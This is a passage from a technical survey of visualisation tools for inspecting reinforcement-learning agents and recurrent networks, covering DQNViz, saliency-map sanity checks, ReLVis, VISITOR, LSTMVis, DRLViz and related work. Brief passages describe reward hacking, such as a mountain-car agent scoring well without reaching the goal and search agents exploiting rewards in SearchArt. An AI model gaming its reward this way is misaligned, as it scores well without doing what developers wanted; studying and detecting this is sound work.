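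The experiments also test only how a finished agent plays, although Wang and colleagues present the rule as a way to improve training. The agent's weights never changed, so it was still just as likely to get stuck, and the rule only helped it get out. To show a benefit for training, they would need to train agents with and without the rule and test them in the same way. The patent also proposes training agents more often on stored steps from successful patterns, but gives no results for this.

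### How guided backpropagation works

The most detailed level of DQNViz shows what the network's 160 convolutional filters respond to. A filter is a set of weights that units in a convolutional layer share. For each filter, the program finds the moment in a chosen segment when the filter's activation is highest, then uses guided backpropagation to trace that activation back to the pixels.

Ordinary backpropagation stops at any unit whose activation is zero. Guided backpropagation also stops every negative slope:

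slope passed back = slope received, if both the slope received and the unit's activation are above 0; otherwise 0

| Unit's activation | Slope received | Ordinary method passes back | Guided method passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The resulting pictures are cleaner, but they no longer measure a pixel's effect on the output. Suppose two units copy the brightness of a pixel, and the output subtracts one from the other. Changing the pixel doesn't change the output, so the ordinary slope is 1 − 1 = 0. The guided method discards the −1 and gives the pixel a slope of 1, so the map marks it anyway.

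The designers ran one segment of play through three versions of the network, from near the start of training, epoch 10 and epoch 120. The last map followed the ball's whole path, but the earlier ones marked only part of it, which the designers thought might explain why the agent had missed so many balls early on. They also found that one filter in the second layer responded to the tunnel in one segment and to the ball in another. If a user labels a filter after watching one segment, the label may therefore be wrong for the next.

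### Tests of saliency maps

A saliency map is useful for debugging only if it would look different for a different network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Maps of the ordinary slopes changed, but the guided maps stayed almost the same, even when no trained weights were left. The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

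In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided maps for these networks looked somewhat different but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A user could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations. The researchers concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help with debugging.

This is a serious concern for DQNViz because a small bright ball on a dark background is nearly all edge, so a guided map might follow it whatever the network had learned. But the maps in DQNViz did change during training, and they start from a filter inside the network, whereas Adebayo and colleagues started from the score for a class. A user could check by running the same segment through a network with random weights. If that network's map also followed the ball, the trained network's map following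 it would not be evidence of learning.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images distorted the original result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that contained a digit and sometimes a second shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. It also passed on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

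These results show that guided maps depend on the weights in some tasks, so the 2018 conclusion was too broad. The results do not show that the maps are accurate in general, because Yona and Greenfeld knew the right answer only because they had designed the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld consider the randomisation test too weak to rank the methods that pass it.

Researchers have nonetheless kept the test as a minimum requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* repeated it in 2021 and found that every method that leaves the slopes unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, still describes guided backpropagation as independent of the model, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier. For Atari agents, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based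 Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) adds a second test of whether the pixels a map marks as important influence the agent's choice. This work has established that a map's good looks are not evidence that it is right, and that a map that barely changes when the weights are randomized on the user's own task can't help find faults there. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell which of the remaining methods is right.

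A saliency map can also mislead the person interpreting it even when it is faithful to the network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three were supported by any further experiment. One claim they consider impossible to test comes from the study by Zahavy and colleagues, who wrote that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver in the game Seaquest as an enemy.

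Atrey and colleagues then tested the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Their agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which seemed to support the idea. Using an editable version of Breakout, they mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side. The bright area did not move with the tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The agent had therefore not learned a general rule about tunnels, though it might have learned to use one in a particular place. The researchers recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and testing each one by changing the game.

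The designers' explanation of why the early agent missed the ball depends on the outcome of this debate. They could have tested that explanation by hiding or moving the ball at different points in its path and recording whether the agent's actions changed. The debate doesn't affect the finding about random actions, because the pattern rule uses only the logged actions and rewards.

### One simple game

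*ReLVis* (Saldanha and colleagues, 2019) criticises DQNViz for being specialised to a single environment with a small set of separate actions. DQNViz can plot the paddle's position as a curve because the paddle moves along one line, and it can search the actions as a string because each of the four actions has its own digit. The expressions for digging and bouncing rely on Breakout awarding different points for different rows. A robot arm's motors may accept any value within a range, so its actions can't each be given a digit unless the developer divides the range into steps, which loses detail.

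The patent includes a version for Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Pong has six actions, and the agent gains or loses one point at a time. The patent suggests that the tool would also suit other games with simple movements, but that useful patterns may be hard to extract from games with elaborate scenes, such as Montezuma's Revenge. For each new game, the developer would need new codes and expressions and a new limit on loop length. In *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined agents with recurrent networks and let users perturb them interactively to test what their memory cells had stored.

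## ReLVis: comparing behaviour across many training runs

DQNViz shows a single training run, but developers often make dozens of runs with different settings before they get a satisfactory agent. Saldanha and colleagues built ReLVis to compare such runs. It draws each episode as a small curve, and the user can arrange thousands of these curves by reward, similarity or place in training. Unlike DQNViz, it can handle actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joint.

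### Why reward totals are not enough

A training run can take days and produce millions of observations, and the developer changes the settings from one run to the next. Charts of total reward help the developer compare runs only if every run uses the same reward function. One of the tasks in the ReLVis paper is to drive a weak car out of a valley and up a steep hill. Suppose one run gives 100 points for reaching the top, and another gives points equal to the car's height at every step. In the second run, a car that spends 200 steps at an average height of 0.5 also collects 100 points, without reaching the top. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

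Saldanha and colleagues describe the developer's difficulty as a lack of situation awareness, a concept from Endsley's 1995 theory of how people keep track of changing systems. Endsley distinguished three levels:

| Level | Meaning for a developer who trains agents |
|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing what happened during the runs |
| Comprehension | Understanding patterns of behaviour between runs and over time |
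| Projection | Knowing what would happen with new settings or a new reward function |

ReLVis supports perception and comprehension but leaves projection to the developer. Developers need projection to choose the next run, so any conclusion they draw from ReLVis about what to change is a guess until they test it in another run.

### How an episode becomes a squiggle

Saldanha and colleagues changed the logging in keras-rl, a library for training agents, to record the state, action and reward at every step. They applied ReLVis to six standard control tasks and present the pendulum, the mountain car and the walker as use cases.

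| Task | Runs | Episodes | Observations | Numbers describing each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 70 | 7,034 | 690,384 | 4 |
| Double pendulum | 3 | 10,963 | 587,385 | 9 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 4,588 | 1,391,966 | 8 |
| Mountain car | 141 | 6,985 | 4,462,205 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 16 | 5,988 | 1,197,447 | 3 |
| Walker | 15 | 15,943 | 3,766,511 | 24 |

ReLVis uses PCA to turn each observation into a point on the screen. It then joins an episode's points in time order to form a curve called a squiggle. An average walker episode has about 236 observations.

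The program uses incremental PCA, which adjusts the plot's two directions each time a new log file arrives. All runs share these directions, so two squiggles with the same shape should represent similar behaviour.

How much information a squiggle loses depends on the task. The mountain car's state is only its position and velocity, so its squiggle is a rotated plot of one against the other and loses no information. The walker's squiggle reduces 24 numbers to 2, so two gaits that differ only in the discarded directions will look the same.

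A walking robot repeats its movements, so a squiggle of the whole episode would be many overlapping loops. For such tasks, ReLVis estimates how long one cycle lasts and draws a single cycle from the middle of the episode. This makes the squiggle readable, but a robot that walks well and then falls at the end may get the same one as a robot that stays on its feet.

### Arranging the squiggles

The opening screen lists each run with its hyperparameters, a small reward chart and five example squiggles. To choose the examples, the program divides the run into five stretches and takes the episode with the median reward from each. The examples show typical behaviour at a glance, but they would rarely include a failure that occurs in one episode out of ten.

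After choosing runs, the user can view their squiggles in three arrangements. The first plots them by episode number and reward. The second uses UMAP to place similar episodes close together, though like any such map it distorts some distances. To keep both plots legible, ReLVis hides any squiggle that would overlap one already drawn, so a rare behaviour in a crowded area may stay hidden until the user shrinks the squiggles. The third is a heatmap called the learning table, which shows how the agent's behaviours change during training.

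Clicking on an episode brings up its reward over time, a video, and line charts of each state variable and action. A squiggle has no obvious meaning by itself, so users have to watch videos of a few episodes of each shape to learn what the agent was doing.

### Pendulum, mountain car and walker

In the pendulum task, the agent must swing a pendulum up and balance it upside down. The reward charts showed that the run with the highest learning rate was the least stable and the run with the lowest rate improved more slowly. A developer could have learned this from ordinary charts, but the squiggles also showed the agents' strategies. In some episodes the pendulum reached the top in one swing, in others it took two, and in some it started at the top and the agent only had to hold it there. In another group of episodes, the pendulum hovered at the wrong angle. The learning table showed that the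 double swing appeared early in training, while the single swing and balancing took longer to emerge.

The pendulum's starting position affects which strategy is possible, so a developer would have to compare episodes with similar starts to confirm this order. The finding is still useful because it shows that an agent can keep improving after it first succeeds. Stopping the run at the first successful swings would have produced an agent that had learned only the slower method.

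For the mountain car, the team compared a sparse reward, which the agent received only at the goal, with a shaped reward equal to the car's height. Line charts of states and actions showed that with the sparse reward, the agent first reversed at full force up the neighbouring hill to gain momentum, and it reached the goal sooner. With the shaped reward, it mostly pushed forward, which gains height at once but is a poor way to reach the top.

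The team also judged that the sparse reward gave more consistent results, based partly on the reward charts. These charts have different scales, so the comparison has the same problem that ReLVis was meant to solve. The share of episodes that reached the goal would be a fairer measure. The squiggles for the shaped reward were longer, which the team took as a sign of more complex strategies, but a car that rolls back and forth for longer also draws a longer curve. The published example compares only one run per reward function, although the team had logged 141 runs of this task, so chance may explain part of the difference.

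The walker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross uneven ground. The reward chart and videos showed that the agent learned a successful gait but could not maintain it. In the learning table, failed behaviours were still common late in training, and the agent eventually lost its best strategies. A reward curve alone would have shown a decline, but not that the robot had returned to its earlier ways of failing. The types of behaviour changed quickly from one episode to the next, so Saldanha and colleagues suggested that a lower learning rate might help, though they do not report trying it.

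Other causes could produce the same picture. Agents take partly random actions during training, and these may have tripped a robot that could otherwise walk. The developer could rule this out by saving the weights and testing the agent without random actions. The agent may also have stored too few past steps to learn from. One of the team's example sets of hyperparameters limits the memory to 30,000 steps, enough for only about 127 average walker episodes. Once the good episodes dropped out of memory, the agent would no longer train on them.

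ReLVis could not have settled the matter because it records nothing from inside the network. A developer could not use it to tell whether the value estimates had gone wrong or units had stopped activating, as they did in the CNNVis case. The evidence for the tool is also limited because the team ran all three use cases itself. The team did not ask outside developers to find a fault, or compare ReLVis with a reward chart and a folder of videos.

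### VISITOR: linking behaviour to activations

Few researchers have built visual tools for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ten works under visual analysis, and ReLVis is not among them. RIVA, a later tool that Metz, Schlegel and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Comprehensive Workflow for Effective Imitation and Reinforcement Learning with Visual Analytics*, does build on the idea of browsing runs. It draws each episode as one coloured pixel, so a long run fits into a small strip. Users can open saved copies of the agent from different stages, and they can step through the environment with a random agent before training starts. In a project on schools of fish, the developers used the random agent to look for faulty values and episodes that ended too soon, which could otherwise have spoiled every later run.

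*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) added a view of the network's internals. It places the states from several agents on one UMAP map and joins each episode's states into a path. It merges nearly identical states and highlights those where paths split, so the user can see where two agents began to behave differently. A second map beside the first shows the network's activations for the same states. If two states are far apart on the first map but close together on the second, the network may have failed to distinguish them, although the user should check this against the original activations. VISITOR can also plot the agent's value estimate next to the reward it later collected. A large gap suggests that the agent has not trained enough on similar states.

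Metz and colleagues tested VISITOR with eight machine-learning experts, who had about 20 minutes for each of three Atari games.

| What the experts had to find | Number who found it |
|---|---|
| Key events in Breakout, such as the ball breaking through the bricks | 8 of 8 |
| Narrow misses by the Breakout paddle | 6 of 8 |
| Always taking the likeliest action as a way to prevent some misses | 6 of 8 |
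| In Seaquest, that the agent had learned to refill its oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| In Seaquest, that the agent had to collect divers before it could refill | 2 of 5 |
| Why the reward stagnated in MsPacman | 6 of 6 |

The Breakout agent chose its actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so it occasionally made an unlikely move just before the ball arrived. Most of the experts identified this cause and proposed a suitable change. This is better evidence than the ReLVis use cases because people other than the toolmakers found the faults. But the study had no comparison group, and a study leader could suggest which functions to use. The experts might have done as well with only the video and a reward chart, which Metz and colleagues say made the tool useful in every task.

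The test provides even less evidence about activations. Only the four experts in the second round could use the activation view, because the developers added it after the first round, and two of the four already knew the tool. In the first round, the experts often found the map of states hard to interpret and had to be encouraged to use it. The average rating of VISITOR for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0 out of 7 after the changes, but the 6.0 comes from only two new participants. VISITOR also works with a fairly small number of agents, and Metz and colleagues cite ReLVis as an example of a tool for larger sets.

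### RLInspect: signs of trouble during a run

Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, took a different approach and plotted several measures of a run's health beside its reward. One of them is the agent's confidence in its actions. RLInspect applies softmax to the Q-values to get a probability p(a) for each action a, and then computes

confidence = 1 + sum of p(a) × log p(a) over all actions

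The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so confidence runs from 0, when all the actions are equally likely, to 1, when only one is possible.

Suppose an agent has two actions with estimates of 10 and 9. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the confidence is 0.16. If the developer doubles every reward, the correct estimates become 20 and 18 and the confidence rises to 0.47, although the agent still prefers the same action. Like total reward, confidence therefore can't be compared between runs with different reward functions. Kalra and colleagues argue that confidence should approach 1 as training converges, but if 10 and 9 are the correct estimates, a perfectly trained agent's confidence will stay at 0.16.

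Kalra and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an agent that balances a pole on a cart. From about episode 650, the agent's confidence fell and its actions changed more between updates. In episodes 666 to 672, the gradients used to adjust its weights were almost zero, and the team blamed this for the drop in performance. The timing doesn't support that explanation, because the trouble began about 16 episodes earlier. The charts showed the developer where to look, but the team doesn't report fixing the agent or testing the tool with users.

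### Newer tools for comparing agents

MARLViz has a similar purpose to ReLVis but compares agents that play together. Lee, Rhee and Shin used it in *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to examine 216 agents from 72 versions of the game Snake. A network condenses each agent's actions into a vector, and the program plots each vector as a point. When the user selects a cluster, charts show which rewards and game settings those agents had in training. Agents with similar behaviour tended to share settings. Some moved mostly straight ahead, covered much of the board and ate often, while others turned more, stayed in a smaller area and ate less. Lee and colleagues call the link between settings and behaviour strong but do not quantify it.

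Kitware's *MIXTAPE* addresses the problem of reward totals more directly. It charts each part of the reward separately, such as points for reaching a target or fighting enemies, so a developer can see when two agents with equal totals earned them in different ways. Kitware has released the core of the program as open source but reports no results from user tests. Alicioglu's 2026 dissertation, *A Visual Exploration Framework for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracks recurring patterns of behaviour through training, relates them to reward, and proposes using them to decide when to stop a run.

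Other tools feed the user's comparisons back into training. With the program in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare groups of behaviours, and the agent learns from their preferences. This method increased final rewards by 69 per cent in six simulated robot tasks. The figure measures how well the agents performed after training, so it doesn't show that users would notice a fault.

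Developers of language-model agents have begun to automate some of this inspection. *SearchArt* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that search for information, reports that writing fixed rules for every kind of reward hacking was impractical because agents keep changing their behaviour during training. It uses one program to look for suspicious scores and another to compare successful and failed episodes by features such as repetition and valid tool calls. Plots of the tool calls during training showed that the agent persistently searched too much.

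## LSTMVis and DRLViz: reading the memory of recurrent networks

A Breakout agent can choose its next move from the last four screens, but a program that reads a sentence or moves through a building needs information from much earlier. Recurrent networks keep this information in a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at every step. LSTMVis displays the hidden states of networks that read text and other sequences, and DRLViz displays those of an agent in a 3D game. Developers use both tools to try to work out what the network has stored and whether an error came from wrong or missing information in the hidden state.

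### How a hidden state changes

At step t, the network combines the current input x with the state from the step before:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

RNN denotes the network's learned function, which is the same at every step. The state h₃ depends on the third input directly and on the first two through h₂. A hand-built network with a single unit could count open brackets by adding 1 for "(" and subtracting 1 for ")". For the text "(a(b))", its state would be 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. Trained networks have hundreds of units, and no one specifies what each unit should track.

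LSTMVis takes its name from the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which protects its memory with gates. Each unit has a cell value that changes as follows:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network uses the current input and the previous hidden state to compute the candidate value and the gates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1. A unit keeps its cell value if f is 1 and i is 0, and replaces it with the candidate if f is 0 and i is 1. A third gate controls how much of the cell value passes into the hidden state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* to display either cell values or hidden-state values, and found the cell values easier to work with.

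### Selecting a phrase and finding its matches

The team first tried a heatmap with one row per unit. They dropped it partly because it drew attention to which units were next to each other, and that order has no meaning, as in LAMVI's grid. The finished tool draws each unit as a line that rises and falls above the words.

The user drags across a span of words and sets a threshold. A unit counts as "on" if its value stays at or above the threshold for the whole span. For the phrase "a little prince", raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 selects fewer units. The user can also require the units to be off on the word before or after, to keep only those that switch on and off with the phrase.

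LSTMVis then searches the dataset, often more than a million words, for other spans in which the same units are on. It ranks them by the number of shared units and breaks ties in favour of spans with fewer extra units on. If the user's phrase selected units 3, 8 and 12, three candidate spans would rank like this:

| Units on throughout the span | Shared with the selection | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 12 | 3 | 1 |
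| 3, 8, 12, 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 8 | 2 | 3 |

The top 50 matches appear one per row, and the user can colour the words by any annotation, such as part of speech. This reverses Shneiderman's advice to show an overview first. Strobelt and colleagues had tried overviews, including projections of all the states, but found few interpretable patterns in large datasets.

LSTMVis never counts a unit as on when it signals with a strongly negative value, because that value is below the threshold. But the sign of a unit's value in an LSTM is arbitrary. Reversing it, along with the weights that set the unit's candidate and the weights that read the unit, would not change the network's predictions. LSTMVis can therefore miss an important unit just because of the sign it happened to get in training.

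### Noun phrases and verb phrases

In their main case study, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical labels. The network never saw the labels. When the team selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. A selection starting with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

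To follow this up outside the tool, the team recorded which units were on for every labelled phrase of more than one word, then plotted the results with PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate groups. This is better evidence than the matches because it covers all the phrases instead of the 50 most similar to a chosen one. But the groups may have separated partly because noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words. Running an untrained network on the same phrases would have provided a baseline, as it did for Rauber and colleagues' maps of digits.

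Single units were seldom interpretable in networks trained on text, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. They were easier to interpret in a network trained on pop songs, where one unit switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when the progression resolved.

The LSTMVis paper's closest example to debugging involves a biologist's network for predicting where proteins bind to DNA. Using the tool, the biologist noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. These observations influenced later experiments, but Strobelt and colleagues do not report whether the network improved. The figures for public use suggest curiosity more than usefulness. The website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only about 10 per cent of users tried the demo, and most of those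 kept to the datasets from the introductory video.

### Why a match does not establish a cause

Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis about what the network has learned. A unit that is active in every noun phrase may only track another unit that affects the network's output. As in the fruit example, someone has to intervene on the network to find out whether the unit itself has an effect.

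Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* for a network that also had two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested whether the network still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test.

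| Subject, then nearer noun | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, then singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop of less than 10 |
| Singular, then plural | 87.2% | Drop of less than 10 | 54.2% |

Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce the network to guessing on such sentences. Lakretz and colleagues could also read the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words, until the second noun overrode it. An LSTMVis user who selected "boys" could easily find matches based on those other units and wrongly conclude that they hold the number until the verb. The two decisive units encode the subject's number with negative values, so LSTMVis would count them as off while they store it.

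Switching off one unit at a time can miss units that contribute. In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", switching off any single unit made no difference, because several carried the same information.

### DRLViz: the memory of an agent in a 3D game

An agent walking through a building has the same problem, but with images instead of words. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied agents in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. In the scenario they gave to expert users, the agent must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. The agent dies if it takes an item out of order. The walls and items move between episodes, and the agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember what it has collected and would benefit from remembering where it saw the rest.

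Convolutional layers condense each image, and a gated recurrent unit, a simpler variant of the LSTM, combines the result with the previous memory. The new memory is a vector of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The last layer uses this vector to compute a probability for each of five actions.

DRLViz draws this memory as a heatmap with a row for each dimension and a column for each step. Positive values are orange, negative ones blue and values near zero grey. An episode of 525 steps fills 67,200 cells. Timelines beneath the heatmap show information from the game, such as when each item was in view. The user can drag a timeline over the memory to look for dimensions that change at the same moments. Users can also filter the heatmap by selecting part of the agent's path on a floor plan, or a cluster on a t-SNE map of the memory vectors.

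Because the order of the rows is arbitrary, DRLViz offers several ways to sort them:

| Criterion | Calculation for each dimension |
|---|---|
| Activation | Sum of the sizes of its values, ignoring sign |
| Change | Sum of the differences between successive values, ignoring sign |
| Stable | 1 divided by change |
| Similar | Difference between its average in a selected interval and its average over the episode |

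A dimension with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and another with 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9 both have an activation of 3.6, but their changes are 0 and 5.4. The stable criterion ranks highly the dimensions that act as flags and hold one value for a long time, but also idle ones, because a dimension stuck near zero hardly changes either.

None of the criteria measures how much a dimension affects the chosen action. Jaunet and colleagues argue that modern training methods make high values unlikely in unused dimensions. This is plausible on average, but a dimension can matter later in an episode without affecting the current action.

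### Errors traced to memory

Three experts in reinforcement learning each used DRLViz for 35 minutes after a ten-minute demonstration. One of them noticed that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed that it was turning around in a dead end, and it later returned to the same dead end. The expert concluded that the agent had not stored the dead end in its memory. That would explain the second visit, but the agent may also have stored the dead end and not used that information. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could train a simple classifier to predict from the memory vector whether the agent had already visited the dead end.

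Another expert's work shows how easily a dimension can be mislabelled. In the first episode, one dimension was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so he took it to mean that the agent had seen the green armour. In a second episode, the dimension started out grey. He found that the first agent had begun with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view. After a third episode, he decided that the dimension recorded both whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had picked up the green one.

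All three experts concluded that the agent dealt with one item at a time and remembered what it had collected, but not where it had seen the others. Nobody retrained an agent to test any of the explanations. The experts rated the t-SNE map as the most useful view, although Strobelt and colleagues had found such overviews unhelpful for text. The zoom was hard to use, and two experts struggled to understand some of the sorting methods. The expert who found the dead end had designed the agent and the task and been the team's main collaborator on DRLViz, so his success is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

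In the first version of the paper, Jaunet and colleagues diagnose an agent's death in more detail. In this simpler scenario, the agent had to survive by collecting health packs and avoiding vials of poison. It had a memory of 512 dimensions and no access to its own health score. One dimension turned blue when the agent took poison and then faded back towards orange, as if it tracked health. Before one death, the agent brushed against a vial that had just left its view, and the dimension did not change. About 20 steps later, it took another vial while picking up a health pack, and died. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the agent's memory still indicated enough health to survive the poison. They could have tested this by replaying the game from the first vial with the dimension set to its blue value, to see whether the agent avoided the second.

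### Erasing parts of the memory

In a larger intervention, the team set chosen dimensions to zero before each decision and had the agent play 100 episodes of the health-pack scenario under each condition.

| Dimensions kept | Steps survived, out of 525 | Health packs | Poison vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 504 | 37.6 | 4.3 |
| The 256 with the highest activation | 494 | 37.9 | 4.7 |
| 12 picked out with DRLViz | 462 | 34.4 | 4.9 |

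Jaunet and colleagues infer that at least half the memory is not essential. That is probably right for this task, but the test was mild because they erased the dimensions that were already closest to zero.

With 12 dimensions, or 2 per cent of its memory, the agent kept about 92 per cent of its survival time. This result looks more impressive, but the team did not test 12 dimensions picked at random, or none. If an agent with no memory also survives for about 460 steps, the 12 dimensions contributed nothing. The final version of the paper leaves out the 12-dimension row. The timelines also showed an obvious change in behaviour that the averages hide. With 12 dimensions, the agent was constantly unsure which action to take, ran in circles and bumped into walls.

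The team also built an interactive web page for erasing parts of a smaller memory by hand, using an agent that has to collect items in a set order. But the paper gives averages only for the health-pack scenario. Averages for the ordered task would have been a stronger test of which dimensions matter, because that task requires the agent to remember what it has collected.

### DynamicsExplorer: when friction changes

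Robot controllers usually learn in simulation because practice on a real robot is slow and expensive. They often fail when real friction or weight differs from the simulated values. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examines a controller that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through its gates to the centre. The controller has a 256-unit LSTM layer and was trained at a single friction value. The team tested it from 12 starting positions at each of 10 friction values, from zero to twice the training value.

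DynamicsExplorer groups the 120 paths by shape and plots each group's friction, distance, time and speed on parallel axes. The two most noticeable failures were that the ball tended to get stuck in an outer ring at higher friction and to roll past a gate at lower friction. The engineer who had built the controller expected the second failure but was surprised that it happened mainly when the ball started at the top right.

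After this discovery, the team trained the controller for another 300 steps with the ball always starting at the top right, and the overshooting disappeared from the whole set of tests. Extra training with random starting positions took about 10,000 steps to do the same. However, the team found the pattern in the ball's paths and starting positions, without using the display of the LSTM's memory. A table of failures by starting position would have led to the same repair.

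To analyze the memory, He and colleagues reduced its 256 units to a few principal components and calculated how much each one added to the score of each action. DRLViz does not show these contributions, and the team found that some components with high values contributed little to the action. They then identified the components that differed between an overshooting run and a repaired one, and searched all the runs for the same pattern. The six closest matches all came from the old controller, and in each the ball overshot near the same gate. The team took this as confirmation that the pattern had contributed to the fault. But the network receives similar images whenever the ball is about to miss that gate, and these would produce similar memory whatever the cause. He and colleagues left direct changes to the memory and tests on the real robot for future work.

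### After transformers

Transformers keep vectors for all the words so far and draw on them through attention, whereas recurrent networks rewrite a single state at each word. Two of the makers of LSTMVis, Strobelt and Gehrmann, worked with Hoover to adapt its search to transformers in *exBERT* (2019). The user picks a word in a sentence, and the tool compares its vector with those of words in an annotated book by cosine similarity and lists the 50 closest matches. In one example, the three researchers hid the verb "escape" from the language model BERT in a test sentence. In an early layer the closest matches were mostly punctuation and words such as "the", but by the middle of the network they were mostly verbs. LSTMVis fell out of development, and the software catalogue ecosyste.ms dates the last change to its code to November 2021. Newer viewers for transformers, covered in a later section,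 trace how internal features contribute to an answer.

Recurrent memory has since returned to language models in a new form. Mamba models carry a state from word to word, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba layers with attention. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) translated the state of several Mamba models into words, using the average slope of the model's final layer with respect to the state. They looked for ideas that a model needs to reach an answer but does not write down. In one model, Mamba-2, they recovered these ideas better from the state than from the vector that passes between layers, on all six kinds of task they tested.

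They also edited what they had read, which LSTMVis did not do, with limited and variable success. For example, if a model has to work out a country and then name its language, replacing Brazil with Mexico in its memory should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. In tasks of this kind, the models often just output the name of the planted idea.

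## The CoinRun interface: what an agent responds to and what it pursues

An agent without memory is easier to inspect than a recurrent one because everything that can influence its next action is on the current screen. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied such an agent in *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article with an interactive viewer. The viewer colours the objects on the screen that raise or lower the agent's value estimate. The team then checked its labels by editing the network, which few toolmakers do.

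The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin, which is the only reward. Hitting an obstacle, such as a buzzsaw or a moving enemy, kills the character. A program generates the layout of each level, so training can use as many levels as the developer wants, but the coin is always at the far right.

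The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, with two small squares in the corner whose shade gives the character's speed. It outputs a value estimate and a probability for each of nine actions. Hilton and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps with an actor-critic method, in which the value function (the critic) guides training and the policy (the actor) alone determines the agent's actions. Since the only reward is a fixed bonus, the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

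### Dividing the value among hidden units

The CoinRun interface divides the value estimate among the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where the team found units that respond to whole objects. The saliency maps in DQNViz instead trace an activation back to pixels.

A simple way to estimate how much each activation contributes to the value is to multiply the activation by the slope of the value with respect to it. This gives wrong results when the value levels off. Suppose the value depends on one activation a through F(a) = 2a − a², and a is 1. The slope there is 2 − 2a = 0, so the activation gets no credit, although setting it to 0 would lower the value from 1 to 0.

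Integrated gradients, the method the team used, averages the slope while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual sizes:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the list of the layer's activations, F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, and ∇F is the list of slopes. The multiplication is done component by component. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 and averages 1, so the activation gets 1 × 1 = 1, the full amount. The team approximated the integral with ten evenly spaced points, which would give 0.9 here.

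The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference without double counting. However, the method explains the value only relative to a layer in which every activation is zero, and a different baseline would give different attributions. The team reports that zero works well in practice because F(0) is of the same order as the average value estimate.

### Grouping and labelling

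The layer has 32 channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. Thirty-two colours would be unreadable, so the program summarises the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation. It collects the attributions from a few thousand screens in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. A small case with three positions and three channels shows the idea:

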